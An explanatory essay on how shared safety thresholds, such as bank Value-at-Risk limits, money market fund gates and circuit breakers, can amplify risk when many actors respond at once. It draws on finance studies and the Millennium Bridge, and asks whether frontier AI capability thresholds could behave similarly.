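# Safety thresholds that amplify risk by triggering the same response across many actors at once

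## How can a safety rule make a danger worse?

A safety threshold is a rule that calls for a protective step once a measure of danger passes a set level. Banks, insurers and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all follow such rules. A rule can protect each organisation that follows it, but if it makes many of them take the same step at the same time, their combined action can add to the danger and leave them all worse off. Economists call this effect procyclicality and have studied it in finance for decades. Safety thresholds for AI are only a few years old, and it is unclear how far the effect applies to them.

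A sell-off in Japanese government bonds in June 2003 shows the effect. An auction of 20-year bonds went badly on 17 June, and banks and hedge funds reportedly began to sell. On 19 June the yield on ten-year bonds, which rises as their price falls, jumped by 0.16 percentage points to 0.69%. Some investors limited their Value-at-Risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. More volatile prices raised that figure even for investors who had bought nothing new. Those over their limit sold, which pushed prices down further. *Overview*, a market survey for the Bank for International Settlements (Packer and Wooldridge, 2003), traces part of the fall to these sales. The limits steepened a fall that had begun for other reasons. *Price Developments of Japanese Government Bonds in 2003*, by three Bank of Japan economists (Nakayama, Baba and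 Kurihara, 2004), attributes that year's swings mainly to changing views of Japan's economy, and lists financial institutions' hedging strategies among several other influences.

### Triggers that many actors share

A trigger is a rule with three parts: something measured, a level at which the rule fires, and a response. For the bond investors, the thing measured was the likely loss on a portfolio, the level was the limit, and the response was to sell. A shared trigger is one that many actors follow, so a single event or reading can make them all respond. They don't have to coordinate. A regulator may impose the same trigger on a whole industry, or firms may copy one another's methods.

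British life insurers shared a regulatory trigger, the "resilience test", which required each of them to show that it would stay solvent if the market fell by a further 25%. A slump in share prices could bring many insurers close to failing the test at once, giving them reason to sell shares while prices were already falling. Danielsson and Shin (2002) report in *Endogenous Risk* that the British authorities suspended the test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the regulator weakened it in the summer of 2002 to prevent forced sales. Officials had evidently judged that enforcing the rule in full would, for the time being, do more harm than relaxing it.

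Supervisors based such rules on the assumption that if each bank was safe, the banking system would be safe too. Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues (2009) call this a fallacy of composition in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation*. When an asset becomes riskier, a single bank acts prudently by selling it. If many banks sell, they help cause a collapse in the asset's price, and then have to take further steps to protect themselves from it.

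### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

Endogenous risk comes from the reactions of those inside a system, while exogenous risk comes from outside shocks, such as storms. Danielsson and Shin argue that endogenous risk does the most damage in financial markets, and they explain why with an example from engineering.

The Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge over the Thames in London, opened on 10 June 2000 to a crowd of thousands. Within moments it began to sway from side to side, so hard that some people clung to the rails. It then closed for more than 18 months. The engineers had allowed for the crowd's weight but not for the small sideways push of each step. A walker takes about two steps a second, pushing left with one foot and right with the other, with about a tenth of the vertical force. The sideways push therefore repeats about once a second, and tests with shaking machines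 later showed that vibrations of one cycle a second set off the sway.

The engineers had some reason to ignore this, since the pushes of a thousand strangers ought to cancel out. The chance that they all fall into step by accident is close to zero. But people on a moving deck shift their stance to keep their balance. On Danielsson and Shin's account, a gust of wind moves the bridge a little and everyone adjusts at the same time, which moves the bridge more and makes everyone adjust harder. The wobble keeps growing after the gust has passed. With enough people on the deck, they are almost certain to end up walking in step.

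Later research has corrected part of this account. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed reports from about 30 bridges and found little evidence that footsteps had synchronised. The most definitive study found that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. They argue that falling into step is a result of the wobble, not its cause. When two people's gaits mirror each other, their sideways pushes cancel on a still deck. If the deck slides left while their feet are planted, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder sideways, while the other's straightens and pushes less. This leaves a net push in the direction the bridge is already moving.

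On average, then, each walker removes a little of the bridge's damping, which is its tendency to lose energy and come to rest. If c is the bridge's own damping and s is the average change per walker, which is usually negative, the total damping with N walkers is c + Ns. It reaches zero when N = −c/s, and beyond that number the sway grows exponentially. Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, found in tests that the critical number was 156. Extra walkers made little difference up to that point, but ten more made the sway rise sharply.

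The corrected account is more worrying for anyone designing a safety rule, because actors can do damage without acting in unison. Their reactions only need to push, on average, in the direction the system is already moving, and the damage may not appear until a critical number of actors react this way.

A rule that works like this is called procyclical because it pushes actors further in the direction the system is already moving. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, uses the term in *Addressing Procyclicality in the Financial System* (2009) for feedback between finance and the rest of the economy that amplifies the business cycle. This feedback makes the financial system magnify shocks that it would usually absorb. Measures of risk often look low while weaknesses build up in a boom, then spike once trouble starts. A rule that relies on them therefore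 permits more risk in a boom and forces actors to cut risk in a downturn.

### When a shared response amplifies a danger

Danielsson and Shin need only two ingredients for endogenous risk: people react to their surroundings, and their reactions change those surroundings. Judging a particular rule takes a finer test. A shared trigger amplifies a danger when four conditions hold together:

1. Many actors read the same signal.
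2. They respond alike.
3. They respond at about the same time.
4. Their joint response worsens the signal or the harm itself.

Researchers at the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre argue that many events can set off a crisis but only a few mechanisms amplify it, so attention should go to the mechanisms.

How many actors it takes to cause this problem depends on their weight in the system. In 2003 a small number of dealers dominated the American market for interest-rate swaps, contracts that investors use to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Packer and Wooldridge report that on 1 August the whole market lost liquidity, meaning that investors could no longer trade easily, apparently after only one or two dealers breached their risk limits and pulled back. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems, but that doesn't rule out the same problem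 there.

Whether actors respond alike depends on their situations as well as on the rule. In the same summer, 70% of the American mortgage securities in one leading index paid interest of between 5.5% and 6.5%. A change in market rates therefore affected many portfolios in much the same way, and their owners all had to make the same adjustment. The rule itself can also make actors more similar. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, a critique of international bank rules then under discussion, argue that the actions of varied investors roughly cancel out in calm times, and that pressing them all to measure risk in similar ways reduces this variety. Not all the evidence supports this claim. Jorion, in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, found only low correlations between the trading results of different banks, which is hard to reconcile with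 the fear that Value-at-Risk limits make banks move as a herd.

As the bridge shows, "at about the same time" means that the responses overlap before the system has settled again. That window may be days in a bond market and would be longer in a slower system.

A shared response becomes destructive when it worsens the harm. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in the building tries to leave at once. This works well if people can use separate exits, because nobody's escape makes anyone else's harder. If the building has only one door, the same sensible decision produces a crush, which may kill people whom the fire would never have reached. Belykh and colleagues list a disaster of this sort. In 2010, more than 7,000 people filled a bridge over the Bassac River in Cambodia on their way to a water festival. The bridge swayed, the crowd panicked, and 456 people died in the stampede.

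A fixed rule can also become more dangerous as the actors following it lose room to respond safely. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market in which financial institutions follow a Value-at-Risk limit. While the institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks, and prices move less than they would without them. Once losses have reduced that capital, the same limit forces the institutions to sell, which magnifies shocks. A good record from quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a shared trigger is safe.

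### The same question for AI

In AI, this question arises mostly with rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of twelve such policies. Nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

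A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. The main companies track three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. A capability threshold has all three parts of a trigger, since tests on the model supply the measure, the framework sets the level, and the response might be tighter security or a delayed release. Some rules use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to change both the measure and the level. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) warns that a threshold based on computing power alone may overlook smaller systems that critical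 infrastructure depends on.

An evaluation suite is a set of tests that developers or outside assessors use to judge what a model can do or how it behaves. Any faults in a suite affect every company that relies on it. Such faults are fairly likely, since Bommasani and colleagues find that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science.

An incident rule states what a company must report or do, and how soon, after an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so somebody has to learn of the failures and act on them.

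Researchers can use dates and prices to document financial rules that amplify risk. The argument that AI safety rules might do the same rests largely on analogy and recent events, so the analogy needs testing. Some proposals already rely heavily on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) designs AI counterparts to the functions of Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, including safety buffers that tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods. The "cycle" in that proposal is the changing speed of AI progress. Unlike an economy, AI capability may never decline and may only grow faster in some years than in others, so there may be no real downturn in which to loosen a rule borrowed from banking.

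AI also has no equivalent of a market price. When one investor sells, the change in price affects every other holder of the asset almost at once. When one AI company responds to a threshold, any effect on the others is slower, perhaps coming after a rival sees its release schedule or a regulator reacts to its test results. If one company's response has no way to affect the others, and the joint response does no harm in itself, the warning from finance does not apply.

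But reformers want to bring about some of the other conditions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that differences between companies' thresholds can lead to uneven protection and a race to the bottom, and it develops common thresholds that outsiders could compare and audit, with each company free to be stricter. The argument has force, because one company's caution achieves little if its rivals press on. But common thresholds would also give every company the same signal, and the companies would probably respond in much the same way. Whether that is dangerous depends on how closely together they act and whether acting together makes the harm worse.

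## How do shared risk limits deepen a financial crisis?

Banks can deepen a crisis when they all respond to it in the same way. When prices swing more widely, a bank at its Value-at-Risk (VaR) limit must either raise capital or sell assets. Raising capital quickly is hard, especially in a crisis, so banks mostly sell, as Japanese bond investors did in 2003.

### The arithmetic of a spiral

Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Suppose that returns follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with an average of zero. A loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations then has a probability of 1%. For a bank with assets A and volatility σ, the loss that it should exceed only 1% of the time is

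VaR = z × σ × A, where z = 2.33.

A bank's equity, E, is the value of its assets minus its debts, so it is the largest loss that the bank can take and still repay its lenders. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, study a rule of thumb under which a bank holds enough equity to cover its VaR. The rule requires that z × σ × A ≤ E, and therefore

maximum A = E / (z × σ).

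A bank that stays at this maximum keeps its own chance of failure constant, at 1% in this case, but to do so it must shrink whenever volatility rises.

If volatility is 4%, a bank with equity of 10 may hold assets of 10 / (2.33 × 0.04), or about 107. If volatility rises to 5%, the maximum drops to about 86. The bank must then sell about 21, a fifth of its portfolio, even though it has not yet lost anything.

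If ten such banks hold the same asset, their sales also lower its price, in this example by 1% for every 100 sold. For simplicity, the example assumes that the banks sell at the old price and that the fall then applies to what they still hold. Together they sell about 215, and the price falls by 2.1%. Each bank loses 1.8 on its remaining 86, which cuts its equity to 8.2 and its limit to 70. Its assets are now worth 84, so it has to sell another 14. Those sales cause a further loss, and the process repeats.

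| Round | Sales per bank, ten banks with the rule | Fall in price | Equity left per bank | Sales, one bank with the rule | Fall in price | Equity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 2.1% | 8.2 | 21.5 | 0.2% | 9.8 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 1.4% | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.01% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 6.7 | 0.1 | under 0.01% | 9.8 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.3% | 6.5 | almost none | almost none | 9.8 |
| All rounds | 49 | 4.8% | 6.4 | 23 | 0.2% | 9.8 |

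By the time the sales stop, each of the ten banks has sold nearly half its portfolio and lost more than a third of its equity. The only outside event was a rise in volatility from 4% to 5%.

If only one bank has the rule, it still sells 21 at the start, but the price barely moves, so it sells only 1.4 in the second round. It loses about 0.2 in equity and ends up smaller and safer, as the rule's designers intended. The other nine banks take a small loss on paper but don't have to sell, and may even buy.

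The number of banks matters so much because each round of sales equals the previous round multiplied by

n × p × A × (1/(zσ) − 1),

where n is the number of banks, p is the proportional fall in price per unit sold (0.0001 here) and A is what each bank still holds after selling. For the second round with ten banks, the multiplier is 0.65, so the sales shrink. With sixteen banks it is above 1, and the second round is bigger than the first. Volatility can have the same effect. If the first fall in price raised measured volatility from 5% to 6%, each of the ten banks would have to sell about 26 in the second round, more than in the first.

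The example assumes that every bank starts at its limit, that they all hold the same asset, and that no bargain hunters buy it and support the price. These are harsh conditions, and much of the dispute over VaR limits is about how often real markets come close to them.

### A measure that looks backwards

Banks usually estimate volatility from past prices, which makes the limit loosest when it ought to be tight. Bräutigam, Dacorogna and Kratz (2019), in *Pro-Cyclicality of Traditional Risk Measurements*, tested this on 11 national stock indices from 1987 to 2018. They estimated value at risk (VaR) from one year of data and compared it with the figure from the next year's data. The later figure could be more than three times the estimate after calm periods, but was well below it after turbulent ones.

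Part of the error arises because calm and turbulent spells last for a while before conditions become more normal. But Bräutigam and colleagues also found a weaker version of the error in simulated returns without such spells, so estimating risk from a window of past losses produces some of it by itself.

The estimates are also unstable. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, tested common risk models on American shares and other assets. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the VaR estimates from one standard setup had a standard deviation of 0.7%, almost as large as the 0.9% standard deviation of the daily returns. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40, which put many institutions over their limits. Under the formula above, a rise of that size cuts the maximum portfolio by 60%, before any losses.

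### From a warning to a set of models

In the late 1990s, policymakers wanted banks to adopt risk systems that responded to market prices. Persaud (2000) gave an early warning about this policy in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, arguing that investors tend to herd and that market-sensitive risk systems could turn this habit into a source of instability. As Jorion summarises the argument, banks' forced sales raise both volatility and the correlations between assets. Higher correlations add to the damage because even a bank that holds many different assets sees them all fall together.

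In *Liquidity Black Holes*, Persaud (2002) traced the problem to a lack of diversity among traders. A market is liquid when people can trade without moving the price much, which requires buyers for what others are selling. If the likely buyers follow the same risk rule as the sellers, they will be selling too.

Daníelsson and colleagues objected in 2001 that the risk models behind the proposed Basel II bank rules treated market risk like the weather, as something people's actions don't affect. Daníelsson (2003) points out in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* that carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but investors change market risk when they all try to protect themselves.

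The critique's main example was the fall of the dollar in October 1998. Banks, hedge funds and even ordinary companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets, expecting the dollar to keep rising. After the Russian default weakened the dollar, they all had to exit the same trade, many through automatic orders to sell at a set price. The dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days.

In the stock market crash of October 1987, the shared trigger was a popular investment strategy rather than a regulation. Investors had protected $60–90 billion of shares with "portfolio insurance", which limited their losses by selling as the market fell. Daníelsson reports that the market dropped 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. Under the strategy, investors should have sold $12 billion of shares over those days, but they managed only $4 billion, which left a large backlog for Monday.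 Economists still disagree about what caused the crash, and some doubt that an American trading strategy could explain a fall in every major market.

Daníelsson and colleagues also expected the rules to make lending more procyclical, since loans look riskiest in a recession, just when the economy needs credit. They doubted that the usual remedy, more disclosure, would help, because publishing the combined positions of all banks would give every bank the same information and could make them act even more alike. In their view, regulation exists to correct for the losses that a bank's sales impose on others, which the bank itself has no reason to count. They objected that the proposed rules ignored these losses.

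Economic models have since made the argument more precise. Daníelsson describes one that he built with Jean-Pierre Zigrand, in which traders differ in how cautious they are and some of them face a VaR limit. The model gives the limit its due. Without it, traders ignore the way their own risk-taking makes a collapse of the whole system more likely, and a tight enough limit can reduce or even remove that danger. But the limit has side effects:

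- Prices and liquidity are lower, and volatility is higher.
- Unrelated assets start to move together, because traders at their limits scale back all their risky holdings at once.
- In some circumstances the market breaks down, with no price at which sellers can find enough buyers.

A shared risk limit stops the less cautious traders from buying when others sell, as they normally would. In the model, a market is guaranteed to work in all circumstances only if some institutions are exempt from the limit. In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk (VaR) limit, and likewise found that the limit lowered average prices and raised volatility.

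*Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, the later model by Danielsson and colleagues, removes fear as an explanation by assuming that banks are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about expected profit. Each bank invests as profitably as it can while keeping its VaR no higher than its capital. The banks trade with "value investors", who buy more as the price falls and whose demand also shifts at random. Everyone forecasts volatility correctly, so the volatility traders expect must equal the volatility their trading creates.

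A bank close to its limit behaves as if it had become afraid of risk, although its preferences haven't changed. In the paper's illustration, outside shocks alone would produce a volatility of 40% a year. Well-capitalised banks keep volatility below that level, but it rises as they lose capital. By the paper's formula, it peaks at about 59%, when banks are weak but still large enough to affect prices. It returns to 40% once the banks have no capital left, because they no longer affect prices.

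Danielsson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. Such models show that a VaR limit can amplify a crisis and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is in a real market.

### Evidence from 2008 and 2020

Adrian and Shin used the accounts of eight large American banks, including Lehman Brothers, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, to test whether the banks followed the VaR rule. They measured leverage, the ratio of a bank's total assets to its equity. Under the rule, leverage equals 1 divided by VaR per dollar of assets, so if VaR per dollar doubles, leverage should halve.

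Value-at-risk (VaR) per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 to early 2007. In the crisis it rose by more than five times its standard deviation in that earlier period. Leverage fell by a similar multiple of its standard deviation between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of VaR to equity, which the rule holds constant, barely changed. The banks were cutting their risks and withdrawing credit when stress was greatest.

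The data fit the rule less closely over the whole period. Among the five investment banks in the group, a 1% rise in VaR per dollar was associated with a 0.38% to 0.48% fall in leverage, while the rule predicts a 1% fall. During the crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, changes in the two measures were nearly one for one. This pattern is consistent with a limit that has little effect in calm times but constrains leverage under stress.

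These figures can't show that a formal rule caused the retreat, because banks have good reasons to cut risk in a crisis whatever their regulators require. Adrian and Shin's own model has no regulators. Lenders cap what a bank may borrow so that it has no incentive to gamble with their money, and under fairly general conditions the cap works exactly like a VaR rule. If the model is right, abolishing the official rule might change little, because lenders would impose much the same limit themselves.

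*Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013) comes closer to isolating the effect of a regulation. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, German banks had moved only some of their loans to a new system that based the capital required for each loan on the bank's own estimate of the loan's risk. The rest still had a fixed capital requirement. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare loans under the two rules within the same banks, which rules out the possibility that the results merely reflect weaker banks using one rule more.

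Lehman's failure raised credit risk across the German economy, and required capital rose by 0.5 percentage points for loans under the new system, which tied capital to measured risk. According to the published version of *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016), banks cut these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans with a fixed requirement. The effect on firms' total borrowing was larger, so firms did not make up the shortfall elsewhere. This is good evidence that a risk-sensitive rule made banks withdraw credit in a downturn. The comparison does not show whether the spiral continued, with the lost credit pushing more firms into default and raising measured risk again.

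Margin calls were a different shared trigger in the market turmoil of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Margin is collateral that traders must post against losses. Many traders use a central counterparty, a clearing house that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the deal. It collects two kinds of margin. Variation margin, usually paid by the end of the day, covers losses that have already happened. Initial margin covers losses that might happen if a trader defaults, so it depends on estimated risk and tends to rise with volatility, much as VaR does.

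BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Review of margining practices*, a joint report by three international groups of financial regulators, calls the episode the most significant test of markets since 2007–09. Clearing houses' calls for variation margin peaked at $140 billion on 9 March. The daily average had been $25 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO Request Comment on Margin Practices Report*, a summary of the regulators' draft. Some clearing houses also made unscheduled calls in the middle of the worst days. Variation margin moves cash from losing traders to winning ones, so the total cash in the system does not fall, but the losers have to find the money at once.

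Initial margin is the closer parallel to a VaR limit. In cleared markets it rose by about $300 billion over the month, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks Comment on Margining Practices Paper*. Traders had to find this collateral while investors were also pulling cash out of money market funds. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO found that initial margin stayed relatively stable for contracts that did not go through a clearing house. The contracts differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that collateral demands need not surge when volatility does, and that they depend heavily on how a rule measures risk.

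The margin figures show that a great many traders received large demands in the same few days, but not how many of them sold assets to pay or how far those sales moved prices.

### Evidence that banks did not move together

The low correlations Jorion found between banks are the main evidence against the spiral. A spiral can occur only if banks start from similar positions, because otherwise one bank can buy what another sells and the price hardly moves. Banks keep their positions secret, so Jorion used their trading revenues and their capital charges for market risk, which depend on VaR. If the banks held similar positions, each of these figures should rise and fall together across banks.

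He studied 11 large American banks. Between 1998 and 2003, the average correlation between quarterly changes in their VaR-based charges was −0.03, and only one of the 55 pairs of banks had a statistically significant correlation. Their trading revenues, which he followed from 1995, had an average correlation of 0.16. In the third quarter of 1998, the period critics of VaR cite most often, the banks' total charge rose by only 4.5%, well within its normal range.

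O'Brien and Berkowitz (2007) reached a similar view in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*. They used confidential daily revenues from six large banks to estimate how each bank's revenue responded to changes in exchange rates, share prices, credit conditions and interest rates. The banks' exposures were small on average and often ran in opposite directions, so a movement that hurt one would help another. The VaR figures had no common pattern either. The exception was interest rates, where all but one of the banks tended to lose money when rates rose, and their exposure grew as rates fell. This similarity matters because the Japanese sell-off of 2003 showed how much harm shared limits can do in that market.

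Jorion also objects that the official limits may seldom have forced anyone to act. The capital charge for trading risk made up only about 2% of the capital large American banks had to hold, and they held more than the minimum. The charge also responds slowly, because it normally depends on a 60-day average of VaR. A bank with spare capital can therefore let its VaR rise without selling. In the worked example, every bank was at its limit when volatility jumped. With enough spare equity, none would have sold and the spiral would not have begun.

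This evidence seriously weakens the broad claim that VaR limits make banks behave as a herd, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the limits amplify rare crises. Jorion notes that his samples were too short to study correlations in extreme conditions, which may differ from average correlations, and that quarterly figures can hide rapid trading. O'Brien and Berkowitz found that all six banks they studied suffered clusters of losses in the late summer and autumn of 1998.

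The small rise in VaR in that quarter is also hard to interpret. A bank that obeys its limit sells until its VaR returns to its earlier level, so a flat VaR might mean either that nothing happened or that the bank sold heavily. Jorion concedes that volatility may have risen while banks cut their positions. Adrian and Shin found this combination in 2008, when the ratio of VaR to equity hardly moved while leverage collapsed.

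Jorion's averages also give small and large banks equal weight. The trading revenues of the two biggest traders in his group, JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America, had a correlation of 0.71, and the two held more than two-thirds of the group's trading assets. He regards this as a possible concern but not a threat to the system, because trading accounts for a small part of commercial banks' risks. But the effect of a spiral in a particular market depends on each bank's share of the trading there. If the two largest banks sell together, the other nine may be too small to absorb the sales, however varied their own positions are.

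## Does an announced threshold cause trouble before it is reached?

A bank sells when it reaches its Value-at-Risk limit, but a threshold that everyone knows about can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. If crossing the threshold brings a penalty, or traps people in a position they want to leave, they have a reason to act early, and doing so may push the measure over the threshold. Investors in American money market funds seem to have behaved this way in March 2020. The evidence from stock exchanges that halt trading after a steep fall is more mixed.

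### Why people act early

Suppose that an investor can take money out of a fund today at a small cost, c. If the investor stays and the fund crosses the line, a fee or a freeze on withdrawals costs a larger amount, L. If p is the chance of a crossing that brings this cost, the investor does better to leave when

p × L > c.

If leaving costs an investor 0.02% of the investment in lost interest and the fee would be 2%, leaving is worthwhile once the chance of a fee exceeds 1%. This is true even if the investor thinks the fund is sound and probably won't cross the threshold.

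A run can develop because p depends on what other investors do. Each withdrawal uses up some of the fund's cash and moves it closer to the line, which raises p for those who remain. An investor should therefore leave if they expect others to, but can safely stay if they expect others to stay. A published line makes a run easier to start because investors can all watch the same number and guess when the others will leave. An AI company that rushed out a model before a capability threshold applied to it would be responding to a similar incentive.

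### The 30% line in money market funds

Money market funds invest cash from companies and households in short-term debt. Investors can normally withdraw on any day, so many use the funds much like bank accounts. "Prime" funds lend to banks and companies, and their holdings can be hard to sell in a crisis. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, one prime fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full, and investors pulled more than $300 billion out of prime funds within days.

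In 2014 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules to make such runs less likely. They took effect in October 2016 and were based on a fund's "weekly liquid assets", meaning cash, certain government debt, and other holdings that turn into cash within a week. If these fell below 30% of total assets, the fund's board could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%. It could also block withdrawals for up to ten business days, a measure called a gate. Below 10%, the fund had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise. Each fund had to publish its weekly liquid assets daily on its website.

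The SEC hoped that fees and gates would give panicking investors time to calm down. Two of its five commissioners voted against the package, as Li, Li and colleagues (2021) recount in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw their money as a gate became more likely, and that a run on one fund could spread to others whose investors feared the same treatment.

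Simple arithmetic shows how close the line was. If a fund holds a share w of its assets in weekly liquid form and pays every withdrawal from them, it reaches the line once investors have withdrawn

(w − 0.30) / 0.70

of its total assets. For a fund with 42% in liquid assets, about the average in early 2020, that is 17%. For a fund with 35%, it is only 7%.

In the two weeks from 9 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, companies and other institutional investors withdrew $96 billion from the prime funds that served them, about 30% of the funds' assets. Li and colleagues at the Federal Reserve compared daily withdrawals from 34 of these funds during the run with those in the previous month. In the calm month, a fund's liquidity made no difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund with weekly liquid assets 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its assets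 a day, compared with an average loss of about 2.7%. The effect was about a third stronger for funds with less than 40% in liquid assets than for those with more than 50%.

Two findings by Li and colleagues suggest that investors were reacting to the rules on fees and gates, not just to a shortage of cash in the funds. First, daily liquid assets, the share that turns into cash within one day, had no significant effect on withdrawals. Funds published this figure too, but it had no bearing on fees or gates. Investors worried only about cash should have paid it at least as much attention as weekly liquid assets. Second, weekly liquid assets mattered less in the run of 2008, which was about as large but came before the 30% line existed. Each percentage point made a difference of 0.14 points to daily withdrawals in 2020, but only 0.02 points in 2008. The 2008 figure is rougher because funds did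 not yet report weekly liquid assets, so Li and colleagues had to estimate them.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since withdrawals reduce a fund's liquid assets. To avoid this problem, *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used each fund's average liquidity in the last quarter of 2019. A fund with 10 percentage points less in liquid assets during that quarter lost an extra 1.1% of its assets a day, or about 20% over the whole run. Without two funds that had unusually high liquidity, the daily figure drops to 0.8% and becomes less certain.

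Persuasive evidence comes from dollar funds based abroad, mostly in Ireland and Luxembourg. Twenty of these funds could impose fees or gates when their liquid assets ran low, and nine could not. Both groups served institutions. The nine funds lost 1.3 percentage points less of their assets a day than the twenty, even though their rules required smaller liquid reserves. The twenty also offered a fixed share price, which alone might have encouraged a run. But American institutional funds had gates and a floating price, and their investors left about as fast as those in the twenty.

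Prime funds for households had the same 30% threshold, but Cipriani and La Spada found no sign that their investors reacted to it. These investors seem to have followed institutional investors instead. Household funds lost 13% of their assets if the company that managed them also ran prime funds for institutions, but 2% if it did not. A run that starts among investors who watch a threshold can apparently spread to others who don't.

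### A reserve that managers would not use

The threshold also changed how managers ran their funds. A liquid reserve exists to pay withdrawals, but a manager who used it would have moved the fund towards 30% and frightened the remaining investors. Managers therefore had an incentive to sell longer-term debt instead, in markets that had almost stopped working. Li and colleagues report that weekly liquid assets averaged 42.3% before the run and 41.9% during it, which suggests that managers could use little of the reserve in practice. Only one fund fell below 30%, and it imposed neither a fee nor a gate.

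A fund with 42% of its assets in liquid form could have paid out the average withdrawal of 30% from those assets alone, but because of the line it could pay out only 17% before investors had reason to fear a gate. In practice, investors became afraid even earlier. In *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around*, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade body, puts the effective floor for liquid assets at about 35%.

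The run eased after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks on 23 March so that they could buy securities from the funds. In an ICI survey, funds said a major reason for selling securities through this programme was to keep their liquid assets well above 30%. The industry had an interest in blaming the rule, but its account fits the Federal Reserve economists' findings.

### Why the SEC removed the link

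In July 2023 the SEC removed the link between weekly liquid assets and fees or gates. No money market fund had imposed either in March 2020, but the SEC concluded that the possibility had given investors a reason to leave and managers a reason to hoard liquid assets. Investors appeared to fear gates more than fees, because they used the funds to manage cash they might need at any time.

Some respondents wanted to let boards impose a gate whenever they judged it necessary, without a fixed threshold. The SEC refused, arguing that investors would worry about when a gate might come, and so might still withdraw early. It removed temporary gates, although a fund in severe trouble may still stop withdrawals permanently while it closes down.

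The new rules also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, without attaching a fee or gate to it. But they added a new automatic trigger, which requires institutional prime funds to charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. The SEC considers this trigger harder to predict. Investors could use a fund's liquid assets from the day before to judge whether it was about to cross the old threshold, but one day's withdrawals don't necessarily show how many other investors will leave the next day.

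That argument is weakest in a run, when one bad day often follows another. Li and colleagues found that a fund with heavy withdrawals one day tended to have heavy withdrawals the next, although the pattern weakened once they allowed for shocks that hit all funds together. Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the reform, asked in *Air Dancers and Flies* whether the compulsory fee would itself cause early withdrawals. She welcomed the end of the 30% link but objected that the SEC had not sought comments on the detailed design of its replacement.

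### Do prices speed up as a trading halt approaches?

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading on stock exchanges when a share index falls by a set percentage in a day. The pause is meant to give investors time to think and buyers time to appear. But investors cannot sell during a halt, so they may sell sooner if they expect one. This early selling can push the index towards the threshold, which researchers call the "magnet effect".

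*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. In the market with the breaker, volatility and trading rise sharply as prices near the threshold, and the higher volatility makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support the model's predictions. A circuit breaker can raise or lower investors' overall welfare, so a magnet effect alone does not prove that a market would be better off without halts.

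China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels on 4 January, the first trading day. It did so again on 7 January, this time within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the rule from the following day. After each 15-minute pause, investors knew that if the index fell another two percentage points, they would be unable to sell until the next trading day.

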